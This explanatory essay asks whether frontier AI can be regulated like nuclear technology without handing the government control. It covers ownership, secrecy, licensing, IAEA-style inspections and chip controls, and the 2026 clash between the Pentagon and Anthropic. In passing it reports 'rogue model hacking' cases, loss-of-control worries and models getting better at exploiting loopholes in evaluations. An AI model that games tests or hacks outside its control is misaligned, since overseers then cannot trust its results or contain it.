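# Can AI be regulated like nuclear technology without giving the government control of it?

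## Three models of regulation and what government control means

Some researchers, company leaders and politicians want governments to regulate the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems roughly as they regulate nuclear technology, with licences, inspections and the power to block a product before its release. They think advanced AI could do harm on a comparable scale. Opponents answer that a government with such powers would end up controlling the technology. Both sides tend to use the words "nuclear" and "control" loosely. Governments treat nuclear weapons and nuclear power stations very differently, and a state can control a technology by owning it, by forbidding its sale, or just by frightening the people who make it.

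### Frontier models and their dangers

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. The leading American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their engineers train a model rather than programming its behaviour line by line. They build a network of simple processing units, feed it huge amounts of text, images and code, and let an algorithm adjust the connections between the units whenever the model makes a mistake. The final numbers describing these connections are the model weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model.

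The calculations that produce the weights, known as training compute, need large numbers of specialised chips. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Few companies can therefore make a frontier model. Copying the weights costs almost nothing, so if a company publishes them (an "open-weight" release), nobody can recall them. Users can also remove the safeguards fairly easily. Many developers instead keep the weights on their own servers and sell access.

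Lawmakers need to define which models count as frontier models. California's 2025 law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), sets the line at training that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting later modifications. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, reject fixed thresholds and define the frontier by capability, because the boundary moves as the technology does. A company can work out before training whether its model will cross a numerical threshold, but the threshold becomes outdated. A capability test stays current, but whoever judges the capability gains some power over the company.

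The dangers raised most often in arguments for strict rules are hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, and California's legislators named all three. The evidence is strongest for hacking. Bengio and colleagues describe a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and they report that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in their operations. In *Project Glasswing* (April 2026), Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

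The evidence on biological weapons is less direct. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models after their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons. Bengio and colleagues consider it hard to tell how much practical obstacles, such as getting materials, would still hinder an attacker.

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time lacked the abilities for this but were improving in relevant ones. By August, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, cited numerous disclosed cases of "rogue model hacking". Those cases make the worry less hypothetical, although a break-in that engineers can stop is still far from a permanent loss of control.

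California's definition of catastrophic risk from AI starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. That is the scale of an industrial disaster, far short of nuclear war. People who have this threshold in mind and people who have human extinction in mind may both call AI "as dangerous as nuclear technology", but they will accept very different amounts of state power to prevent the harm. The definition also excludes any harm the federal government lawfully causes with AI.

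### Where the nuclear comparison came from

People were comparing AI to nuclear technology before the current models existed. In a much-quoted example from Stanford University in March 2019, Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, put AI among the few technologies that are "both promising and dangerous", and cited nuclear weapons and nuclear energy as the precedent, as The Stanford Daily's *Bill Gates, Gov. Gavin Newsom speak at unveiling* (2019) records. He also noted that governments had developed nuclear technology almost entirely by themselves, whereas AI was developed in universities and companies, so officials knew less about it. Four years later, Gates used the comparison to reassure people. Fortune (2023) reported that he listed AI with cars and nuclear weapons as inventions that had frightened the public, and dismissed the idea that AI would destroy humanity.

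In May 2023, three leaders of OpenAI turned the comparison into a proposal for an institution. Their post, *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), called for "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, their term for AI far more capable than people. The IAEA is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material into bombs. The new agency would inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment, but only above some threshold of capability or computing power. Companies would need no licences below that threshold, and the agency would stay out of questions such as what an AI may say. The post also mentioned a different possibility, in which major governments set up a project that absorbs many of the existing efforts. Companies would keep their models under the first plan but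 might lose them under the second.

Klyman and Piliero (2024) note in *AI and the A-bomb* that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed an AI equivalent of the IAEA, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested an equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors in the United States. The IAEA mostly monitors governments, whereas the NRC regulates electricity companies.

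Researchers have used the comparison just as variously. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works and sorted them by the problem they address:

- the early years of a transformative technology, when scientists and governments first tried to control the atom;
- international security and strategy, including arms races and deterrence;
- international institutions and agreements, with the IAEA as the favourite model;
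- domestic safety regulation, where authors study nuclear power alongside aviation, medicines and finance.

The domestic group is the newest, and Hatz finds it rather optimistic about adapting existing methods. Her main conclusion is that an analogy can be useful even where the two technologies differ. People can use it to borrow concepts such as deterrence, avoid a policy that failed, or make a radical idea respectable enough to discuss. That is a fair answer to critics who think the differences alone rule out the comparison, but it does not help much in choosing a regulator. Anyone who wants to copy an institution still has to show that its particular powers would work on AI.

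### Weapons, reactors and banks

The US government owns its nuclear weapons, keeps the knowledge of how to build them secret, and reserves the decision to use them for the president. Private companies take part as contractors and cannot sell a warhead to anyone else.

Private companies own and run most American nuclear reactors, but it is illegal to operate one without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC can refuse a licence or shut a plant down, but it does not own the plant or choose who buys the electricity.

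Finance is a third model, where private firms do business under two kinds of supervisor. Government examiners inspect banks. A private body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), writes and enforces rules for securities brokers, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises FINRA.

"Nuclear-style" regulation of AI can mean state ownership and command, as with weapons, or private ownership under licence, as with reactors. In much of the public argument, some people attack one while others defend the other. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest article in AI Frontiers, argues that AI has no scarce ingredient like enriched uranium that exporting countries could withhold. It recommends learning from bodies such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). But the FDA can keep a drug off the market until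 its maker has shown that it is safe, which is much closer to how the NRC regulates reactors than to arms control. The article does seem to favour standards for particular uses of AI over a licence for each model, so it disagrees with supporters of reactor-style licensing, though less than its title suggests.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) groups the FDA, the NRC and the aviation regulator under "approval regulation", in which a company must make a case for safety before it may release a model. It treats secrecy as a separate tool, modeled on the Atomic Energy Act, which lets the government classify research even when private scientists did it. To stop somebody publishing research, the government would have to show an American court "direct, immediate, and irreparable" harm, which it can rarely do. Mark and Scher expect courts to accept a licensing scheme for models much more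 readily.

A serious objection to this separation is that AI has no hard line between peaceful and military work. Klyman and Piliero point out that a power company can run a reactor without ever making bomb-grade material, so governments can draw a fairly hard line in nuclear technology. But an AI model that helps a chemist design a medicine could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. If the same model is both a commercial product and a weapon, a government that sets out to license it may come to want to command it as well.

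### Five forms of government control

"Government control" covers at least five different powers. Each has familiar examples outside AI.

| Form | What officials can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Hold the technology as public property | The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation, owns dams and power stations |
| Command over use | Tell a private owner what to do with it | In 2020 the White House ordered General Motors to make ventilators |
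| Veto over release | Forbid its sale or publication | The FDA can refuse to approve a new drug |
| Privileged access | See or use it on terms that others do not get | US telephone companies must build networks that police can tap with a court order |
| Informal pressure | Get their way without a legal order, because the owner fears their other powers | In 1962 President Kennedy pushed US Steel into withdrawing a price rise, partly by steering defence contracts to its rivals |

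A government can have one of these powers without the others. The FDA's power to refuse a drug doesn't let it force a company to make one. But one power can also lead to another. A company that needs official consent for its next product has good reason to do what officials want on matters no statute covers, so a veto tends to bring some informal pressure with it. Informal pressure is also the hardest of the five to see, because there may be no order for anyone to challenge. Axios' *AI+ Government* described American AI policy in June 2026 as "case-by-case interventions without clear rules", which is roughly how informal pressure looks to outsiders.

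### When regulation becomes control

A government regulates a technology's risks by naming a harm, limiting the conduct that could cause it, and leaving other decisions to the owner. It controls the technology if it also makes those other decisions, such as what the technology is for, who gets it first, and perhaps which company prospers. Government ownership and command are clearly forms of control, but a veto could be either regulation or control.

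If a regulator may block a release only on safety grounds but also decides what counts as safe, whether the government controls the technology depends more on whether anything binds the agency to its standard than on who writes it. Without such a constraint, an official who dislikes a product can raise the standard to block it. But if writing and applying the standards were enough to amount to government control, nearly every licensing agency would have it, including the FDA and the NRC.

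American courts have dealt with a similar problem in cases about licences for speech. Mark and Scher draw four safeguards from those cases: clear standards, a prompt decision, review by a judge, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. Courts might not require all four for AI models, because Mark and Scher doubt that free-speech law protects model weights, but the safeguards are still a decent test of whether a veto has limits. The burden of proof is hard to carry over because approval regulation starts by making the company prove safety, while the speech cases make the government justify its refusal. A workable scheme probably needs both, with the company first having to prove safety and the agency then having to justify any refusal in court.

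The dispute over Plan B, an emergency contraceptive pill, shows how the test works in practice. In 2011 the FDA concluded that the pill was safe to sell without restrictions. Kathleen Sebelius, the cabinet secretary who oversaw the agency, overruled it, keeping the pill behind pharmacy counters and requiring a prescription for girls of 16 and under (FDA Law Blog, 2013). In April 2013 a federal judge, Edward Korman, struck down the restrictions as politically motivated. He doubted that Sebelius had the power to give the order, and wrote that even if she did, her decision was "arbitrary, capricious, and unreasonable" (JURIST, *Increased Access to Emergency Contraception in Tummino is Good Policy*, 2013). The government dropped its appeal that June.

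The legal power to restrict the drug was the same before and after Sebelius stepped in. The separate scientific finding exposed the problem with the order. RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, quotes Korman's point that the refusal was not really the decision of the agency that Congress had entrusted with the scientific assessment. If one official had written both the finding and the order in private, Korman would have had much less to compare.

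The review was also slow. More than a year passed between the order and the ruling, and the whole dispute lasted twelve years, according to JURIST. A pill is still worth selling after a delay like that, but a court victory after a year could come too late to be worth anything to the developer of a frontier model. In April 2026, Anthropic described Claude Opus 4.6 as its next-best model after Mythos Preview, and by October it was offering Opus 5.5.

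Secrecy makes the AI version harder still. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* reports that a presidential order of June 2026 told national security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. It is sensible to keep such a test secret, because a developer could train a model to do well on a published one, and models have become better at exploiting loopholes in evaluations. But a company that cannot see the standard cannot easily argue to a judge that officials misapplied it. An agency could publish the kind of harm it is looking for and the level that triggers a refusal, keep the individual test questions secret, and let a judge inspect them in private. Without some arrangement like this, a veto on safety grounds comes close to government control over release, even if every decision is right.

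This leaves room for agreement on the veto itself. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* attacks the government's arbitrary use of its powers, but notes that Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe deployments.

### A model that can hack

Imagine that a company has finished a model that can find unknown flaws in the software of banks, hospitals and power grids, and write programs that exploit them. The company keeps the weights on its own servers and wants to sell access to the public. Its customers would include security teams repairing their own systems and criminals breaking into other people's. An intelligence agency might want the model too, and might prefer that nobody else had it.

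Without a regulator, the company that builds an AI model controls whether it is sold. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to offer Mythos Preview to the general public. It gave access to a group of launch partners that included Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. By October it had a programme with three tiers of access for security professionals. The decision may well have been prudent, but a private company made it and chose which organizations could use the model first to find flaws in their own software.

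Government control depends partly on the grounds on which an official can stop a model's release. Others can test a claim of harm such as "this model helps an amateur break into a hospital." They can't test "this company has been difficult," and an official could cite "the national interest" in either case. Control also depends on timing. A regulator can still cut off access after sales begin if the weights are only on the company's servers, but a ban comes too late once the company has published them.

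Government control depends partly on who can demand the model's use. A government could have the power to keep a model from criminals without having the power to make the company run it for the intelligence agency or hand over the weights. Under rules like those for nuclear weapons, the state would already have the model. A reactor-style licence would not give the state the right to demand its use or its weights, although officials might try to bargain for such a right while reviewing the application.

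A court or supervising agency might overturn the decision if the company appeals, and Congress could change the law. But a refusal also affects hospitals that want to use the model to find their own weaknesses, and a mistaken approval could leak people's records. If only the company could appeal, the process would at best address objections to a refusal, not to an approval.

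## How nuclear weapons are governed, and what copying it would mean for AI

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave the U.S. government ownership of nearly everything needed to make an atomic bomb. It also set secrecy rules and let the government hire contractors to do the work. Presidents kept the power to decide when to use the bomb, and over the following decades most other countries accepted inspections under a treaty. Someone who wants nuclear-style rules for AI could copy one of these arrangements without the others.

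### Public ownership

Congress created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission with five members and gave it ownership of the country's plants for producing fissile material, the plutonium or enriched uranium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. The Commission also owned the material itself, including any that a private laboratory might later produce with its own money. The Commission would compensate the laboratory and might let it keep the material on its premises.

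Congress was less strict about ore and small-scale research. Private companies could mine uranium but needed a licence to sell or move what they mined. A research plant could stay private if it was too small to make enough material for a bomb "within a reasonable period of time". Congress allowed private reactors in 1954, but under the U.S. Code's *Production facilities* section, the government is still the exclusive owner of plants that make fissile material, except for licensed plants and small research plants.

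The AI counterpart of a production plant is a data centre where a company trains frontier models. People usually compare chips to fissile material because nobody can train such a model without them, but training doesn't use chips up, which makes them more like centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The product is the model's weights. Copying the 1946 Act literally would make the government the owner of the data centres, the chips and the weights.

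The exemption for small plants carries over fairly well. California's threshold for a frontier model is 10^26 operations. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can do about 10^15 operations a second, and a developer might get 40% of that in practice. On a single chip, the training would therefore take

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 seconds,

or roughly 8,000 years. A university with 500 of these chips would need about 16 years, and a company with 32,000 would need three months. Officials could put the line somewhere in between, although they would have to move it as chips improved.

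Government ownership is much harder to copy. The government had already built the nuclear plants during the Manhattan Project, so in 1946 Congress mostly told the president to transfer them from one public body to another. Frontier AI developers are private companies, and a government that took their property would have to compensate the shareholders. The 1946 Act is therefore a weak precedent for taking over these companies, though some people expect governments to do so.

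### Information that is secret from birth

Officials normally have to classify information to make it secret, but Congress made nuclear information secret by default. It defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using that material for power, except what the Commission chose to release. Such information is "born secret", meaning the restrictions apply from the moment it exists, even if a scientist works it out alone from public sources. The maximum penalty for disclosing it with intent to injure the United States was death.

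According to Arvin Quist's history, *Security Classification of Information* (2002), Congress was continuing the controls of the Manhattan Project. Physicists had started withholding results even before the project. Mark and Scher recount how they kept back a measurement showing that graphite would make an excellent moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong, gave up on graphite and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Their programme might have gone quite differently if they had known the American result. A paper on a new way to train AI models could conceivably help a rival as much, which is probably the best argument for secrecy in AI research.

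The main court test came in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer who had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry, spent six months working out how a hydrogen bomb operates. He read public sources, visited weapons plants with official permission and interviewed employees, all without a security clearance. His editors at The Progressive, a small left-wing magazine, sent a draft to the Department of Energy for comment. Officials replied that the draft contained restricted data. The editors refused to hold the article back, and the government sued.

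On March 28, 1979, in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Robert Warren barred *The Progressive* from printing the technical parts of its article on the hydrogen bomb. He accepted that nobody could use the article to build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but he worried that it could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and get the bomb sooner. Only five countries had one at the time. He also reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would damage press freedom, which people could later restore, while wrongly allowing it might result in nuclear war.

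The magazine's lawyers relied on the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren thought the cases differed because the Vietnam study was about past events and the government had shown little harm beyond possible embarrassment. Most importantly, he wrote, Congress had passed a specific law against disclosing restricted data. A similar law on AI research would presumably strengthen the government's case in court.

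The order lasted six months. In that time, a researcher found two mistakenly declassified weapons reports on the shelves of the Los Alamos library. Then a hobbyist named Chuck Hansen described his own reconstruction of the design in a letter to a senator, and a Wisconsin newspaper printed it. The government abandoned the case, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc* recounts, and Morland's article appeared that November. No higher court ruled on whether the secrecy rule was constitutional. The lawsuit may even have helped spread the secret, because a group of government scientists complained that by suing, officials had confirmed that Morland's design was largely right.

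Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, argue that this law already covers some AI. A model that explains how to build a nuclear bomb may be disclosing restricted data, even if it pieced the explanation together from public sources, as Morland did. If a company publishes weights from which users can extract such an explanation, the weights themselves may be born secret. If the model stays on the company's servers, where filters can block the answer, perhaps only the answer is born secret. Zhang and Henderson also think that a developer's public warnings about nuclear risks could be used as evidence that it had reason to expect harm. That would unfortunately reward companies for keeping quiet about those risks.

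A secrecy law for AI research in general would be a much bigger step. Mark and Scher find no existing authority for one, so Congress would have to create it. They argue that the physical barriers to developing AI are much lower than those to building a bomb, so officials could hardly monitor secrecy without a robust classification scheme. RAND, a research organization, points out that a company can keep its weights in one place and guard them, but the know-how behind them is dispersed. The Future of Humanity Institute ranked ten federal powers by how likely the government was to use them on AI for national security, and the born-secret doctrine came last.

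Secrecy of this kind gives officials a veto over publication and partial control over who may work in the field. Under the 1946 Act, a contractor could not show anyone restricted data until the FBI had investigated that person and the Commission had agreed. Frontier developers employ many foreign citizens, so a clearance rule might well hurt them more than a ban on publishing papers would.

### State laboratories with private staff

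The U.S. Congress let the Commission pay outside organizations to run its plants, so the Commission did not have to employ all the physicists itself. These organizations had to accept frequent inspections, follow the Commission's safety and security rules, and ask its permission before subcontracting. The president decided at least once a year how much fissile material they should produce.

The weapons laboratories still work much this way. The University of California ran Los Alamos from 1943 to 2006, and Triad, a partnership that includes the university, has run it since 2018. The government owns the site, the equipment and the weapon designs. The contractor employs the staff, earns a fee and can lose the contract. In 2014 a drum of radioactive waste from Los Alamos burst in an underground repository in New Mexico. The Energy Department later opened the contract to competition, and Triad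 replaced the previous operator.

An AI company in this position would train models in a government data centre, on government chips, and the government would own the weights. The company could keep its name and most of its engineers, but officials would choose what it built and for whom, and they could bring in a competitor if it refused. The government would both own the technology and control its use, even though nearly everyone involved would have a private employer.

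The arrangement suits nuclear weapons because the government is their only customer. Frontier AI developers have vast numbers of users, whose payments now fund the research. A state laboratory would have to serve those users as well or give up that revenue.

### The president's sole authority

Under the 1946 Act, the Commission could make weapons only with the president's express consent, renewed at least once a year, and the president decided when the armed forces received them. The president's authority to order their use rests on his position as commander-in-chief and on practice since the Truman administration. According to *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026), the president can now order a launch from anywhere on Earth, and nobody else has to agree. An aide carrying a briefcase, the "football", follows the president, who proves his or her identity with a card, the "biscuit".

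The US president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike is the clearest case of command over use. The AI counterpart is the decision to release a model or to run it for a particular purpose. Gibbons points out that the heads of companies like OpenAI and Anthropic already decide alone when to release models, which could eventually harm millions of people if users with bad intentions misused them. She finds the nuclear comparison useful mainly as a warning about leaving so much to one person. Most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority, members of Congress have proposed limiting it for first use, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to decide.

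Her warning applies to state control as much as to private control. If Congress copied sole authority for AI, the decision would move from a chief executive to a president, but one person would still make it. The usual reason for the nuclear rule is that an enemy missile can arrive within about half an hour, which leaves no time for a committee. That reason mostly doesn't apply to AI, because a company can wait some weeks before it releases a finished model. Speed might matter if engineers had to shut down a model that was already breaking into other people's systems, but that would justify only a power to stop it.

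Nuclear weapons also have permissive action links, which are locks that open only with a code. Klyman and Piliero report that the Americans shared this technology with the Soviet Union, and they quote Jason Matheny, a former White House security official, who wanted to find an equivalent for AI. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes something similar, hardware that could shut down a large group of chips if the group exceeded an agreed limit. Whoever held the keys would have a veto over training, but the lock would give them no power to make anyone use the chips.

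### From the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

While Congress was debating public ownership at home, American officials were proposing it for the whole world. In March 1946, a group that included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, suggested that an international authority should own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear work, from uranium mines to enrichment plants. Countries would keep only the safe activities. The group doubted that inspectors could police rival national programmes, because a plant for peaceful purposes looks much like a plant for bombs. If the authority alone could run such plants, any national plant would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to guess at its purpose.

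Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a version of the scheme to the United Nations that June. He added that no country should be able to veto punishment for a violation, and that the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to lose its veto. In December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission backed the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan never took effect, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

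The nearest AI counterpart to the Baruch Plan is an international laboratory with the sole right to train the most powerful models, similar to the joint project that OpenAI's leaders mentioned in 2023. The laboratory would be publicly owned, but not by any one government, an arrangement that hardly anyone in the American debate about state control seems to have in mind. It would also face the same problem as Baruch's plan. The leading country would want working inspections before it gave up its advantage, and the others would not want to accept inspections until it had done so.

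The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, required much less. Five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep them for the time being, but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire any and to accept inspections, in return for keeping the right to peaceful nuclear technology. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

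AI Frontiers describes the resulting system as essentially an export cartel, in which suppliers of nuclear material serve some countries and refuse others. An AI version might offer countries access to frontier models if they agreed not to train their own. That would give foreign governments a veto over a country's whole AI industry, and few countries seem likely to accept that for a technology with so many ordinary uses.

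### What the inspectors do

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries keep their promises under the treaty. A government first declares all its nuclear material and describes the plants that handle it. After that, its operators keep accounts much like a shop's stock records, with a simple balance for each period:

unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

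Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kilograms of plutonium, receives 50 and ships 60. It should have 190 left, so if inspectors measure 189, one kilogram is missing. The IAEA assumes that eight kilograms may be enough for a bomb. But measurements are never exact, and a plant that handles eight tonnes of plutonium a year with an error of 1% has an uncertainty of 80 kilograms, or ten bombs' worth. Inspectors therefore also seal containers, install cameras, and wipe surfaces for traces of material that shouldn't be there.

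If the inspectors find a violation, the IAEA's 35-country board can report it to the UN Security Council. The Council can impose sanctions unless one of its five permanent members vetoes them. The IAEA cannot seize material or close a plant itself.

*The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) calls the record of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) extraordinarily successful, except in Iraq in the late 1980s. Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from inspectors, who looked mainly at the sites it declared, and the IAEA later sought wider access. The paper credits the agency with helping to reverse several other violations, though not North Korea's, and counts Iran as a success so far. In 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Inspectors can tell other governments that something is wrong, but those governments still have to decide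 what to do.

The IAEA's power is a form of privileged access held by an international body, but the system also strengthens national governments. Each country has to run its own accounting system for nuclear material, so its officials must be able to inspect the private companies that hold any. An AI treaty would probably have the same effect. To declare the country's large training runs to foreign inspectors, the American government would first need a way to find out about them from the companies.

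Al Ramiah and colleagues sketch what that would involve. Governments would keep a global register of advanced chips and record each change of owner. Sellers would verify their customers' identities, and officials would audit computing records for training runs above a set limit. The limit would be set by computing power, because tests of a finished model can miss dangers that nobody has thought of. Experts would revise it whenever a model matched earlier performance with less computation. The aim is to be able to halt the largest training runs, so the scheme combines this access with a veto that applies before a model exists.

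### How well chips and weights fit

The whole system of nuclear controls depends on the physical properties of plutonium and enriched uranium. AI chips share some of these properties, but model weights share almost none of them.

| | Fissile material | Advanced chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producers | A few countries, in large plants | Very few companies | Few at the frontier, many just behind it |
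| Detection | Inspectors can find tiny traces | Officials can track sales and large data centres | Very difficult, since they are only a file |
| Civilian uses | Few, mainly power, research and medicine | Very many | Very many |
| Copying | Impossible | Requires a chip factory | Costs almost nothing |

The case for the comparison rests on chips. Klyman and Piliero think the differences matter more overall, but they consider the need for a finite physical input a real similarity. They estimated in 2024 that the United States and China together had more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. Even AI Frontiers, which rejects the nuclear model, reported in 2025 that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominated the production of the most advanced chips and relied on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Chips are also easier to account for than plutonium, since an inspector can count them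 exactly. Anyone trying to train a frontier model in secret would need thousands of them and a great deal of electricity.

The objections are serious, though. Afina and Lewis stress that nuclear materials have unique signatures, so inspectors can detect a secret plant from minute traces. Chips have none, and smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of Nvidia's chips into China. Inspectors also learn less from counting chips than from measuring plutonium, because eight kilograms of plutonium are dangerous whoever has them, while a data centre might be training a model that can hack or just recommending films. To find out which, an inspector has to look at the computing records. Because ordinary businesses own so many chips, a government that wanted to watch all of them would need access to a large part of the economy.

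Chip controls also tend to weaken with time. AI Frontiers expects Chinese companies to catch up eventually with the leading chipmakers, and thinks more efficient methods may reduce the need for the best chips. It also argues that keeping a country from its first nuclear weapon matters enormously, because even an old and crude one transforms the country's position. The value of AI rises more gradually with its quality, so a country that cannot get the best model can still do a great deal with the next best. But AI Frontiers leaves open the possibility that superintelligence could change this by giving its creator a lasting lead.

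Model weights fit the nuclear weapons regime worst. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, but running a copy takes far fewer, so anyone who steals or downloads the weights avoids most of the controls on chips. American officials faced this problem in January 2025, when they wrote the first export-control category for model weights. They exempted weights that a developer had already published, as *The open weight paradox*, a forum post, explains. They could do little else about files already in circulation. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule.

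Afina and Lewis concluded in 2023 that safeguards like the IAEA's would not work for AI. They also wrote that there was no hard evidence of catastrophic risk, a claim that is harder to defend after the hacking results of 2026. Their technical argument has held up better, but it applies mainly to finished models. A government could use chips to find out who is training the largest models, and perhaps to delay some of them. AI Frontiers itself accepts that export controls can cause delays. To do this, officials would need records from chip sellers and data centres, and possibly a veto over the largest training runs, but they would not need to own the models or control their use.

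## Powers the US government used over AI companies in 2026

Congress has not created a regulator for frontier models, but between February and July 2026 the US government told every federal agency to stop using one leading developer's products, made the same company withdraw its two best models, and persuaded another to limit a launch. Officials relied on laws about military purchasing and exports, and at least once acted without relying on any law. Anyone proposing a nuclear-style regulator should compare it with these existing powers.

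### Two limits in a military contract

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts of their later quarrel with the company, which are mostly undisputed, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic let the military use Claude for hacking operations and for analysing foreign intelligence. Its terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means using weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, and it could not change the model or switch it off after delivery.

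For some time the Pentagon did not seem to object to Anthropic's restrictions. It gave the company a top-secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, officials asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing surveillance law was not written with AI's capabilities in mind. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

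Hegseth's position has some merit. Elected politicians make the law, and a commander should not need a supplier's consent in the middle of an operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, later said Anthropic had expected the Pentagon to call for permission if it needed an exception. But a promise to obey the law protects citizens only as much as the law does, and Amodei had complained that the law on surveillance was out of date.

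On February 24, Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Hegseth said that if Amodei refused, the Pentagon would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with any agency or anyone affiliated with the military. Or it might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law passed in 1950, lets the president require companies to accept government orders and fill them before other customers' orders. The White House used it in 2020 to get ventilators from General Motors. President Biden made milder use of it in 2023, requiring AI developers to report the results of their safety tests, but Trump later revoked that order. Hegseth's threat to use the act against Anthropic went further than either. General Motors didn't object to how hospitals used its ventilators, but Anthropic had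 never offered Claude for autonomous weapons, so its lawyers could have argued that the Pentagon was demanding a different product. No court had to decide the question, because Hegseth didn't carry out the threat. The threat still matters because it suggests that officials considered using the act to command the use of a private model.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump posted an instruction to every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and said that no company that did business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

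### The supply-chain designation in court

In 2010, Congress passed the first of the two laws behind the designation because it worried that foreign parts and software would leave military systems open to attack. The law lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military computer systems if there is a risk that "an adversary" would sabotage or subvert them. He must first consult his officials, find in writing that no less drastic measure would be enough, and notify Congress. The law does not let him bar a supplier from selling to other agencies, or tell defence contractors whom they may deal with in their other business.

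The agencies quickly complied anyway. On February 28, because of the ban, the NRC turned down an internal request to use Claude. The SEC told its staff to make Claude inaccessible. Both agencies are formally independent of the president, and both are popular models for an AI regulator. They were acting as customers, so their compliance doesn't prove that they would change a safety decision under pressure. But it gives some reason to doubt that an independent AI agency would resist the White House.

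More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic because they worried about being associated with it. The company estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if they stayed in place. It sued in California on March 9, and Lin suspended the measures on March 26, less than four weeks after Trump's post.

In her final ruling on August 27, Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the designation broke the 2010 law. The government's only justification was a four-page memorandum, written after both social media posts, in which Michael warned that Anthropic might use hidden access to disable Claude during a war. By August, the government had largely dropped that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than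 other AI models. Its remaining argument was that officials did not trust the company.

The government's conduct made even that hard to believe. Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security a few days before he called it a danger. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." According to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency (NSA) began using Anthropic's Mythos model in April.

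Lin still allowed the Pentagon to choose another supplier. She also rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would probably appeal.

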